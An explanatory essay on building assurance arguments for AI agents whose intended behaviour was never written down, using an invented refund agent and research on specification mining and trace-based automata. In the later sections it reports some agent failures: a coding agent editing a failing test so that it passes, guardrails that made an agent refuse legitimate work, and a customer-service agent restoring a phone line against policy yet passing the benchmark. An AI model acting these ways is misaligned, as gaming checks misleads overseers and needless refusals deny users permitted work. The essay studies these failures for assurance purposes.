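# Assuring AI agents when no one wrote down the intended behaviour

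## What does an assurance argument need, and what breaks when the intended behaviour was never written down?

An assurance argument, or assurance case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. If the property is safety, it is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare providers have since adopted it, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

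An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a database query or a payment function. To argue that an agent behaves as intended, people need to know what was intended. They would normally look in a specification, which states what the system must, may and must not do, and judge the agent's behaviour against it. Many organisations deploy agents without a specification and may later try to reconstruct one from logs, code, prompts and documents. Whether an assurance argument can rest on that reconstruction depends on what the argument needs from a specification.

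### An invented refund agent

In an invented example, a retailer runs an agent that handles refunds. The agent has four tools, which look up an order, verify a customer's identity, issue a refund, and escalate a case to a human. Its prompt is short. The retailer also has a public help page about refunds and the logs of 1,000 runs that ended in a refund.

The agent looked up the order before issuing the refund in all 1,000 runs and verified identity before issuing it in 940. Eighty refunds exceeded $200, and the agent escalated none of them because the escalation tool had a configuration error that nobody had noticed. The help page allows refunds for 30 days, but the code allows 45. Nobody at the retailer had written down which of these behaviours and limits were intended.

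### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, build an assurance case out of claims, argument and evidence. A claim is a precise statement about the system and its environment. Evidence is a body of tests, analyses and reviews that measures something about the system. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, including the conditions under which that reasoning holds. A very small case for the refund agent could run to three lines:

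> The claim is that the agent looks up the order before it issues any refund. The argument is that the log records every tool call in order, and that future runs will resemble the logged ones. The evidence is that in all 1,000 logged runs that ended in a refund, the order lookup came first.

People tend to leave out the middle line. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework for AI safety cases that placed evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. In the refund case, the same omission would hide an assumption that could easily be false, since the retailer may change the prompt or the model next month.

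*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates a measured claim, which records what the evidence is, from a useful claim, which records what the evidence means. In its software testing example, the measured claim is that the tests reached a certain level of coverage of the program's structure, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. Inferring the useful claim from the measured one requires a justification and sometimes a side condition, for instance that the testers measured coverage on the compiled program and not on the source code.

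In the identity check example, the retailer measured that the agent verified identity first in 940 of 1,000 runs. The useful claim would be that the agent verifies identity whenever it should, but the retailer can't show this because nobody recorded when the agent should do so.

The difficulty shows up in the arithmetic as well. To weigh evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby use ratios such as this one, from the statistician I. J. Good:

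log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

Here C is the useful claim, E is the measured claim, and P(E | C) is the probability of getting E if C is true. A large positive value means that the evidence strongly favours the claim. Suppose the retailer wanted an identity check every time. Sixty exceptions cannot occur if C is true, so P(E | C) is zero and the logs refute the claim. Suppose instead that the retailer wanted to exempt customers who had already signed in, and that about 6% of customers had. Then a well-behaved agent would make the check about 940 times out of 1,000, and the same logs support the claim. With no recorded intention, C has no settled content, so neither probability has a value, however many runs are logged.

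### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification was the right one. NASA's systems engineering handbook puts the distinction as two questions about a finished product: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" The handbook also says that engineers must have a baseline of specified requirements, with acceptance criteria for each, before verification begins. If testers then observe a discrepancy, meaning any departure from the required or expected result, they should stop and write a report.

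A tester at the retailer could not write that report. Eighty refunds above $200 went out with no human involved, but the tester could call this a discrepancy only if there were a rule that sends large refunds to a human. Some such rule probably exists, because there is an escalation tool, but the tool's existence does not establish the threshold or even that the tool was meant for large refunds.

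Validation could at least begin. Someone could show the head of customer service the 60 runs without an identity check and ask whether they look acceptable. The answers would be useful, but someone would still have to turn them into a rule before anyone could test the agent on new runs.

Verification alone is not enough, even when a specification exists. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly describe the case of Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. Spoilers and thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing, and the high-level requirement that they must not deploy in the air was sound. The detailed requirements defined "on the ground" numerically. The spoilers required either more than 12 tons of weight on each of the two main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots, and the thrust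 reversers required the weight condition. The pilots expected a crosswind and landed banked to the right, so the weight came down on only one side, and the wheel that touched the runway skimmed over the water and turned too slowly. Neither condition was met, so the software followed its detailed requirements and activated neither system. The aircraft hit an embankment beyond the end of the runway, and two of the 70 people aboard died.

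Hawkins and colleagues can place the fault in the step from the high-level requirement to the detailed ones because the engineers had both levels of requirement. The mismatch between the retailer's help page (30 days) and its code (45 days) might be a fault of the same kind, or the extra 15 days might be a deliberate grace period that the retailer prefers not to advertise. Nobody can tell which it is, because no document takes precedence over both the help page and the code.

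*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and that investigators have attributed all of them to failures in validating the requirements. It cites as an egregious example the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, where the manufacturer had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The record outside aviation is more mixed. Hawkins and colleagues list inadequate software testing among the causes of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe whose engines probably shut down too early during descent. Still, the aviation record is striking because the verification methods are ordinary, mostly code review, static analysis and testing. These methods can be very effective when there is a good specification to check against.

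Bloomfield and Rushby also say that whoever builds the application must describe the environment, set the requirements, analyse the hazards and validate the result. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build on, cannot do this because it does not know where the model will be used. For the refund agent, the retailer has to do this work.

### Desired behaviour, defined intended behaviour, implementation

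Aviation has also produced the most exact vocabulary for the missing piece. In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a workshop that led to three "Overarching Properties", meant to be sufficient grounds for approving a product for use on an aircraft. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA memorandum that does not count as official guidance, explains them through three terms:

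- The desired behaviour is the set of needs and constraints that the stakeholders express, including those that come from regulations and from the safety assessment.
- The defined intended behaviour is the record of the desired behaviour. A collection of requirements is the typical example.
- The implementation is the thing for which someone is seeking approval.

The working group avoided familiar words such as "requirements" and "verification" on purpose, because people tend to ignore the definition of a word they think they already understand. The properties themselves are short:

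- Intent: the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to the defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact, where "unacceptable" means that it compromises the safety assessment.

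All three Overarching Properties (OPs) refer to the defined intended behaviour, so Holloway writes that it "must exist to allow possession of any of the OPs to be shown". There has to be a record of it, but the form is fairly flexible. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, mention a drone project that used a physical model in place of conventional requirements.

Without a record of the intended behaviour, Intent has nothing to apply to. The retailer's managers may hold firm and sensible views about identity checks, but there is no text that could capture those views well or badly. Correctness no longer applies either. A product can have Correctness without Intent if it does exactly what a mistaken record calls for, but the refund agent has no record to follow, so it is neither correct nor incorrect.

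Innocuity is the odd one out. If no record requires anything, then every part of the agent is a part that the record does not require, and the property stretches to cover the whole agent: nothing it does may have an unacceptable impact. That is still a meaningful statement, provided somebody has done a safety assessment to give "unacceptable" a sense. The retailer could decide that paying an impostor is unacceptable and look for evidence about that alone. (In doing so it would have written the first line of a specification, since the desired behaviour includes whatever constraints the safety assessment identifies.)

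There is some precedent for relying on Innocuity. Daw and Holloway describe a neural network that monitors battery health in an aircraft's power supply system. The assurance work established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about how representative the data were. It is doubtful how far this carries over to the refund agent, because a battery monitor has a narrow job and the agent moves money. Holloway explains that Innocuity exists partly so that builders can reuse existing components that do more than the product needs. A language model is an extreme case, since almost everything it can do is unrelated to refunds.

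### The 4+1 principles

Hawkins and colleagues come at the same problem from the standards for software in aircraft, railways and cars. The standards differ a good deal in wording and detail, but the paper extracts four principles that they share and a fifth that cuts across the rest, hence "4+1":

1. Define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards.
2. Preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into more detailed ones.
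3. Satisfy the requirements.
4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.
5. (The "+1".) Match the confidence established in all of this to the software's contribution to system risk.

Hawkins and colleagues note that, for the third principle, requirements must be clear, detailed enough and verifiable before anyone can show that the software satisfies them. A record of 1,000 order lookups in 1,000 runs is surely useful, but it cannot show that the agent satisfied a requirement nobody had stated. Autonomous systems that use AI bring further gaps in assurance. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse what causes uncertainty in assurance arguments for these systems and identify extensions to conventional safety assurance that, combined, may reduce the gaps somewhat.

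For the refund agent, the first principle fails completely, so the second has no intent to preserve. The fourth is least affected. A few people could review the list of four tools and ask what might go wrong, such as a refund to an impostor, two refunds for one order, or a large payment that no human sees. They could do this without knowing what anyone originally intended, and they would probably find the broken escalation tool in the process.

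The retailer can fairly object, citing the "+1", that it needs much less confidence than an aviation authority would demand, because a mistaken refund loses some money and annoys a customer but does not bring down an aircraft. But it cannot decide how much evidence it needs until it has said what the evidence is supposed to show.

### Why a pile of examples does not fill the gap

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) deny that a training set can replace a specification in a safety argument, even though much software now works without a specification by learning from examples of what people wanted. They accept that nobody can write a complete set of rules for recognising a pedestrian, which is why developers train a model on examples instead. But a training set is finite and may not represent the inputs the car will meet, whereas a specification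 covers a whole class of cases, possibly infinitely many. The most dangerous situations are often rare, so the training set may contain few examples of them, and road conditions can drift away from the training data over time.

Training does not verify a model either. It fits the model to the examples, so the result is "correct by construction" with respect to them, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. Agreement with the examples is therefore weak evidence about anything else.

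Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much a developer loses. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, recommends a long list of verification and testing methods, more or less strongly according to the level of risk. For each risk level *a* they computed the share of methods that remain usable:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all methods *m* of one type. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still apply the method and 0 if they cannot, and R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The averages over the standard's four risk levels were:

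| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Testers need almost no understanding of a system's internals, but without a specification they lose about half their methods. The table treats these two obstacles separately, while a language-model agent with no specification faces both. A method that works under both obstacles must also work under each one alone, so on this scoring at most 0.26 of the verification methods and 0.52 of the testing methods could still apply to such an agent. The figures rest on the authors' judgement of which methods apply and on a standard for cars, so the exact values matter less than the pattern.

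The retailer's 1,000 logs resemble a training set more than a specification, because they are a finite list of cases. But they contain less information about what people want than a training set does, because people usually choose the labels in a training set, whereas the logs record only what the agent did.

Later guidance for machine learning still relies on written requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a full process for arguing that a learned component is safe. The process takes as an input the safety requirements of the surrounding system, which domain experts are expected to write or derive from regulation.

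### Language-model agents in 2026

Researchers now call the shortage of usable specifications the "specification bottleneck". According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it affects every kind of checking because formal verification needs properties to verify, conformance testing needs criteria, and runtime monitoring needs conditions to monitor. *The Missing Layer* (2026) describes turning human intent into something a machine can check as a discipline that has yet to mature. Automatic translation from plain language has not yet solved the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that it tends to produce well-formed formal rules with the wrong meaning, and warned that verification based on such rules risks false assurance.

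*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) shows the value of a written policy. It examines 456 published runs of a benchmark in which agents do customer service for a telecom company. In one run, the agent read that the contract on a phone line had ended, restored the line anyway, and got a passing score because the benchmark checked the outcome and not the steps the agent took. The policy forbids restoring such a line, so a checker that compares the whole run with the policy catches the violation.

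The benchmark's own scoring failed 231 of the 456 runs. Huang's rule checker flagged another 160 that the benchmark had passed, bringing the total to 391, and two further methods brought it to 407. Huang warns that the remaining 49 "are not evidence of compliance", since the framework doesn't cover failures that none of the stated requirements express. Without a telecom policy, the rule checker would have had no rules to apply, and the 160 runs it added would have kept their passing scores.

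## What can be learned by watching an agent run?

The retailer has no refund policy to check its agent against, but it does have 1,000 logs. For more than twenty years, software engineers have used specification mining to automatically extract rules or models of behaviour from source code or from records of program runs, such as these logs. The result is called an inferred specification because it is reconstructed after the system exists.

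*A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* (Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli, 2025) covers 110 papers on mining rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Engineers compare the mined rules with the original specification to check whether the product does everything it should, search them for unexpected behaviour, or keep them as documentation. The retailer has no original specification to compare with, but it can still use the rules to document what its agent does, and someone may notice unexpected behaviour in them.

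Miners produce either a state machine that describes whole runs or a list of separate rules. The refund logs can yield both.

### From traces to a state machine

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results in one run. The events must be in the right order, because that order is most of what a miner learns. In *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026) mined rules from network traffic at 21 receivers whose clocks all started at zero. When they merged the recordings without correcting for this, one rule's score rose by 79.9 percentage points, because events on different continents seemed to happen close together. If the retailer's order and payment systems keep separate logs on separate clocks, the same kind of error could make a lookup that came after a refund seem to come before it.

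The remaining steps follow Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, who built state machines from the runs of language-model agents. They first map each message to a symbol from a small alphabet. For a tool call, the symbol is usually the name of the tool. With L for looking up the order, V for verifying identity and R for issuing a refund, three invented runs of the refund agent look like this:

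- Run 1: L V R
- Run 2: L R
- Run 3: L V L R (the customer first gave the wrong order number)

The choice of mapping limits what anyone can learn later. A $12 refund and a $900 refund are both R here, so mining can't find a rule about refunds over $200. The retailer could use separate symbols for small and large refunds, but someone would have to pick the dividing line before the mining starts.

The next step is to build a prefix tree, which has one state for every distinct beginning of a run. The three runs have seven beginnings: the empty one, L, LV, LVR, LR, LVL and LVLR. The tree reproduces only the logged runs, so it rejects any run that departs from them, even if it is sensible.

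The last step merges states that count as equivalent. Cho and colleagues merge all states that the same symbol leads into. L and LVL become a single state, and so do LVR, LR and LVLR. Four states remain, a start state and one for each symbol, with these arrows between them (the numbers count how often the runs followed each arrow):

start → L (3), L → V (2), L → R (2), V → R (1), V → L (1)

This is a finite-state machine, or automaton. It accepts a run if the run can follow arrows all the way from the start. It accepts L V L V R, which nobody logged, and rejects V R, because no arrow leads from the start to V. (Cho and colleagues also delete an arrow that the runs followed only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. That makes sense with thousands of runs, but with three it would delete real behaviour.)

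Merging makes the machine useful on new runs, but it can also lose a safeguard. Suppose run 2 had never happened, so that the agent verified identity in every logged run. The machine would still accept L R, a refund with no identity check, because it would still have an arrow from the start to L, and run 3 would still supply the arrow from L to R. The merged state L records only that the last call was a lookup, not whether a check came before it.

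K-tails, an older method from 1972, avoids this particular mistake. It merges two states only if the same continuations, up to *k* symbols long, can follow both. In the example without run 2, only V can follow the first lookup and only R can follow the second, so with *k* = 1 the two lookups stay separate and the machine rejects L R.

The price is a larger machine that may cope less well with new runs. Cho and colleagues measure this with replay fitness, the share of a run's symbols that the machine can follow:

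fitness = symbols followed / symbols in the run

Fitness is averaged over runs that were not used to build the machine. On the retail part of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents, the paper's own method gave 19 states and a fitness of 1.000. With *k* = 1, k-tails gave 47 states and 0.997, which seems a small loss. With *k* = 2, it gave 875 states and 0.888. By Gold's theorem, no method can always recover the true machine from examples of its behaviour, so whoever picks the merging rule has to decide which mistakes matter more.

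### Common behaviour as correct behaviour

*Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) introduced specification mining under that name. Automatic checkers needed rules to check programs against, and programmers were reluctant to write them. Ammons and colleagues reasoned that "common behavior is often correct behavior", because a program that has passed some tests mostly uses its software libraries correctly. Their tool recorded a program's calls to a library, cut the traces into short sequences of related calls, and learned an automaton from them with a variant of k-tails. A component called the corer then deleted the transitions that a run was unlikely to follow, and a person could inspect the result.

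One experiment concerned cut and paste in X11, a windowing system. A program that claims ownership of the selected text must pass on the timestamp of the event that triggered the claim. A tool that mines rules from execution traces could not infer this one from the full set, because several programs broke it. So an expert mined a draft rule from one program's trace and checked each further program against it. When a program failed, the expert examined the failure and either widened the draft or discarded the trace.

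The expert threw out five of the 16 traces. Two came from programs with bugs, and three from programs that used the same mechanism for a different, harmless purpose. The remaining traces produced a six-state machine that closely matched the rule in the X11 conventions manual. The corer's results still differed from the expert's judgment on five of the 27 states in the last automaton before trimming.

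This succeeded, but the expert could recognise the bad traces because the rule was already written in English in the manual. The refund agent has no manual. No one has debugged it either, the way widely distributed X11 programs had been debugged, so there is less reason to think its usual behaviour is right.

### Candidate rules and support

The miner can instead start from a long list of candidate rules and drop the ones that the traces contradict. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes a tool called Daikon that does this for the values of a program's variables. At chosen points in the program, Daikon fills in templates such as "x is never zero" and "x is less than y" with every suitable variable. It tests each candidate against the recorded values and drops it if it finds a single counterexample.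 It reports the rest as likely invariants, meaning properties that probably always hold at that point.

Ernst and colleagues first tried Daikon on small textbook programs that came with formal specifications. One of them adds up the elements of an array. They ran the program on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements, and Daikon recovered the textbook's rules. It also found a crucial rule that the textbook had left out, which is that the stated length must equal the array's actual length. Daikon also reported that the length always lies between 7 and 13, which was true of the test data but had nothing to do with the program's purpose. This rule disappeared when they drew the arrays from a different distribution.

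Dropping a rule at the first counterexample works badly when the traces contain bugs. *Perracotta* (Yang, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a tool that mines rules from such imperfect traces. The tool divides a trace into parts and computes the share that satisfy a rule, which the user can compare with a threshold (Xia, 2006, *Presentation of Perracotta*). It inferred 56 interesting properties of Windows, such as rules for using locks. According to the University of Virginia, Yang then checked Windows against these properties and found many previously undetected bugs. A rule with exceptions can therefore be valuable, because some of the exceptions may be bugs.

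For the refund agent, the matching measure is support, the share of relevant traces in which a candidate rule holds. With the escalation tool broken, no logged run contains an escalation. Mining the logs gives this:

| Candidate rule | Runs in which it holds | Support | Kept at 100% | Kept at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order before refunding | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Never escalate a refund | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
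| Verify identity before refunding | 940 of 1,000 | 94% | No | Yes |

With a support threshold of 100%, the miner drops the identity check, which has 94% support and is probably a real safeguard, but keeps "never escalate a refund", which is a configuration error. Lowering the threshold to 90% restores the identity check but doesn't remove the error. No threshold can do both, because the error has 100% support and so passes any threshold that the identity check passes.

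Lowering the threshold also lets in rules that hold by coincidence. "Never refund more than $200" holds in 920 of the 1,000 runs, so at 90% the miner would keep it, even though it may hold only because most orders are cheap. The retailer may well have wanted "escalate refunds above $200", but that rule holds in none of the 80 relevant runs.

A statistical test doesn't fix this. Daikon has one, to filter out rules that hold by coincidence. Suppose a variable could take *r* equally likely values, including zero, but never took the value zero in *s* samples. The probability of that happening by chance is:

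(1 − 1/r)^s

Daikon reports "never zero" only if this probability is below a limit, which Ernst and colleagues set at 1% for their article. A comparable assumption for the refund agent is that it escalates one refund in twenty at random. The probability of seeing no escalation in 1,000 refunds would then be 0.95^1000, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. The rule "never escalate a refund" easily passes the test, and correctly, because the escalations are missing due to a broken tool and not by chance. Ernst and colleagues explain that the test decides whether an invariant is worth reporting and does not give the probability that the invariant is correct for all inputs.

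Support also depends on which runs count as relevant. Kekatos and colleagues use two scores that are easy to confuse. Coverage is the share of target events that have a matching earlier event, and confidence is the share of those earlier events that the target then follows. In the retailer's logs, an identity check came before 94% of refunds, so coverage is 94%. A refund followed every identity check, so confidence is 100%, but only because the retailer kept just the runs that ended in a refund. The logs leave out the runs in which a customer failed the check and the agent refused the refund, which would probably be the best evidence of what the check is for.

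### Candidates from a language model

Daikon can only find rules that fit its templates. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) replaces the templates with a language model that reads the source code and proposes candidate rules. The paper's tool, Oca, then runs the project's tests and drops every candidate that turns out false, much as Daikon does. On open-source Java projects, 28% of the surviving rules called a project-specific method, which Daikon's templates cannot express.

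Arvan and colleagues also checked a sample of the rules by hand for false positives, which are rules that held in the test runs but do not hold in general. The false-positive rate was 18% for Oca and 76% for Daikon. When they used the rules to test programs with 25 real bugs, Oca's rules exposed nine and Daikon's exposed four.

These are large improvements, but recorded behaviour still determines which rules are kept. A language model shown the refund agent's four tools would surely propose "verify identity before every refund", but the first of the 60 exceptions would eliminate that rule.

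It seems to help more if the model is also told that something went wrong. *SemLoc* (2026) compares two sources of rules for locating the faulty line in a program. Daikon worked from passing tests, while language models were also given the failing tests. The models supplied only 3.4 rules per program, compared with Daikon's 78, but their rules ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs, compared with 3.8% for Daikon's. *SemLoc*'s explanation is that Daikon "can only generalize what the passing runs did", whereas the language model can state what the code should compute. Adding Daikon's rules to the models' rules made the results worse.

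### Fitting the machine and doing the task

Cho and colleagues tested most directly how much can be learned by observing language-model agents. They built state machines for twelve public datasets, in which agents fix code, browse the web, operate a desktop or serve customers. The machines are small, with 7 to 43 states, and their replay fitness on held-out runs is at least 0.997.

This high fitness is meaningful because the machines also reject sequences that aren't real runs. On the eight datasets of real runs with outcome labels, they rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real sequences in shuffled order. They were weakest at detecting a missing step. When Cho and colleagues deleted one symbol from a real run, the machines rejected between 61% and 98% of the results, depending on the dataset. This weakness matters for the retailer because a skipped identity check is a missing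 step.

They also worked out how many runs such a machine needs. If the machine has *r* arrows, and each appears in at least a share *p* of independent runs, then the chance of missing any of them is at most δ after this many runs:

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

The refund machine has five arrows. If the rarest appears in 1% of runs, 461 runs give a 95% chance of seeing all five, so 1,000 logs are plenty. If the rarest appears in one run in a thousand, the retailer needs about 4,600 logs for the same chance. An arrow leading to escalation has had zero probability for as long as the tool has been broken, so no number of logs from that time would reveal it.

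So the machines are good descriptions. Cho and colleagues then asked whether a run that fits the machine is more likely to have succeeded. They measured this by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores better than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

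Replay fitness had an AUROC of about 0.50 because nearly every run fits the machine perfectly, whether it succeeded or failed, so nearly every comparison is a tie.

Fitness could even rank a bad run by the refund agent above a good one. If the agent gives an impostor a refund without an identity check, it produces the run L R, which the machine from the three example runs can follow to the end, so the fitness is 1. If the retailer then repairs the escalation tool, and the agent looks up an order, verifies the customer and correctly passes a $900 request to a human, that run scores only 2/3 because the machine has no arrow for the last step.

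Cho and colleagues did much better once they used the machine to compute other features and trained a classifier on runs labelled as successes or failures. The features include how often a run visits each state, how many errors occur there, and how surprising each step is. To measure surprise they estimate the probability of symbol *a* in state *q*:

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (Σ C(q, a′) + |A|)

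Here C(q, a) is the number of times *a* followed *q* in the training runs, the sum runs over all symbols, and |A| is the size of the alphabet. The surprise is −log₂ P, in bits. Suppose all 1,000 refund runs were either L V R or L R. After a lookup, an identity check has a probability of 941/1,003 and a surprise of 0.09 bits. An immediate refund has a probability of 61/1,003 and a surprise of 4.04 bits.

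So the 60 runs without a check stand out, but only as unusual. They would stand out just as much if the agent were right to skip the check every time. The classifier learns from the labels whether a surprising step is a bad sign.

With labels, the classifier's AUROC on held-out runs reached 0.941 for tau2-bench's telecom tasks. It was 0.779 for the retail tasks, which most resemble the refund agent's work, and 0.703 for the one synthetic dataset. These predictions are useful, but at 0.779 the classifier would rank a failed run above a successful one in more than a fifth of comparisons.

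The structure alone was no help on the customer-service runs. Cho and colleagues built one machine from the successful runs on tau2-bench and another from the failed runs, and the two were identical because the agents took the same kinds of steps and differed only in how often they took each one. The machines did differ on SWE-agent, a dataset of coding runs, where the successful runs used 9 states and the failed runs used all 25. But the 16 extra states came from rare variants in the tools' output, so even this difference may reveal little about what the agents did wrong.

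A single machine for tau2-bench also fitted the runs of four language models perfectly. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the machine more than the model does. Having one machine for several models is convenient, but it also means that the retailer could switch to a worse model and see no change in fitness.

### Where the judgement comes from

The labels in Cho and colleagues' experiments came with the datasets, whose makers had decided what counted as completing each task. Such labels can be wrong, as Huang found with the telecom benchmark. The retailer has no labels. To create them, someone would have to go through the logs and decide which refunds were right.

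*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers. A language model sorts the agent's commands and the computer's replies into categories, merges categories that mean the same thing, and rewrites each run using those categories. A learning algorithm called Alergia then turns 20 rewritten runs per computer into a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability for each transition.

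The result is meant to describe the agent's strategy. On one computer, the chain shows that after the agent discovered it could run any command as administrator, it took control at once in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues can call this inefficient because the goal was to take control of the computer. They also add a success or failure label to the end of each run before the learning starts. Both judgements depend on a goal that was fixed in advance and easy to check, whereas a goal such as "issue refunds properly" is much harder to check.

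*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and turns past behaviour into rules for future behaviour. The system takes a history of normal runs, works out which tools the agent calls and in what order, and summarises the conditions under which each sequence makes sense. A new run counts as normal if its order fits patterns in the history and its content is coherent. In the paper's medical example, an agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails the coherence check, even if it calls its tools in a familiar order.

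Liu and colleagues tested the system on a healthcare scenario and a procurement scenario, each with 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs, and report F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal runs that trigger an alarm, and 1 is perfect. The scores may be somewhat inflated, because the benchmark's abnormal runs break either the order or the coherence of a task, the two things the system checks. The system also caught attacks by a company's internal red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses.

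Most of the judgement here is in choosing which past runs to call normal. If the retailer put all 1,000 logs in the history, the first escalated refund would look abnormal because no escalation had occurred before. A refund without an identity check would follow a familiar order of steps, so only the coherence check could catch it. Adding good runs later would not help much, because Liu and colleagues designed the method so that new data can add relationships between tools but never remove them.

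*AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) starts from failed runs instead. It uses 461 documented failures of coding agents, each with one action that a reviewer marked as anomalous. In one illustration, the user asks for a bug fix and forbids changes to the tests, but the agent edits a failing test so that it passes. AgentGuard turns this into a guardrail, a rule with five parts: when it applies, what not to do, what would make the action acceptable, what to do instead, and which stage of the work it covers. The method condenses the 461 findings into 15 guardrails, which the agent receives as written guidance when they are relevant to its task.

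Dai and Wang then ran a coding agent on 100 new tasks, three times with the guardrails and three times without. Each task contained a step designed to provoke bad behaviour. The guardrails reduced the share of abnormal runs from 69.0% to 26.7% and raised the share of successfully completed tasks from 21.7% to 35.0%. The main drawback was that the agent sometimes refused legitimate work.

In AgentGuard, the judgement comes from the reviewers and from the task instructions, which state what the agent may and may not touch. Its rules therefore don't have to meet a support threshold. A reviewer who marked a single $900 refund as a mistake could give the retailer the rule "escalate refunds above $200", even though that rule has no support in the retailer's logs. But the reviewer would have to know that a human should have seen that refund and that the limit is $200.

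## What can behaviour alone never reveal about intent?

The retailer would not learn that large refunds need a human by logging more runs. Mathematical results on learning show that there are limits to what anyone can infer from behaviour, even with unlimited data and perfect algorithms. Each result depends on assumptions, some of which are more favourable than the retailer's real situation.

### Learning from positive examples

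In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold studied a learner that receives examples from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. A language here is a set of sequences, so the set of all acceptable refund runs counts as one. The examples are all positive, meaning they belong to the language, and every member of the language eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, whatever the order of the examples, it eventually reaches the correct guess and never changes it.

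Some simple collections of languages defeat every learner. Suppose the retailer may want to limit how many orders the agent looks up before a refund, since a customer who tries many order numbers could be guessing. With L for a lookup and R for a refund, the acceptable runs under each possible limit are:

S₁ = {LR}, S₂ = {LR, LLR}, S₃ = {LR, LLR, LLLR}, …, S∞ = any number of lookups, then R

A miner could always guess the lowest limit on lookups per run that fits the logs. It would find any finite limit, but if there is no limit, it would keep raising its guess forever. It could instead switch to "no limit" after seeing, say, seven lookups in one run. But if the limit is exactly seven, no later log would contradict the mistake.

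Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, proves that no learning strategy can identify all of the sets S₁, S₂, … and S∞ from examples alone. In the proof, a learner receives examples from S₁ until it settles on S₁, then examples from S₂ until it settles on S₂, and so on. A learner that changes its guess forever never identifies S∞, which contains all the examples, and one that stops changing is stuck on a wrong answer for some set. Simple finite-state machines accept each of these sets, so the difficulty does not come from complicated rules.

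Dana Angluin later worked out when positive examples are enough. As *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) presents her 1980 condition, a procedure must be able to list, for every candidate language S, a finite set of examples T such that no candidate S′ satisfies:

T ⊆ S′ ⊊ S

Behaviour can reveal the intended rule only if a few telltale examples rule out every stricter candidate. Prohibitions often fail this condition. If the candidates are "refund any product" and, for each product in an endless catalogue, "refund any product except this one", then any finite log will be missing some product, and that product might be the forbidden one.

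A finite list of candidates always satisfies the condition. If the retailer knew that the lookup limit was three, five or none, a single acceptable run with six lookups would show that there was no limit. But somebody would have to draw up that list, and they couldn't use the logs to justify leaving a candidate off it.

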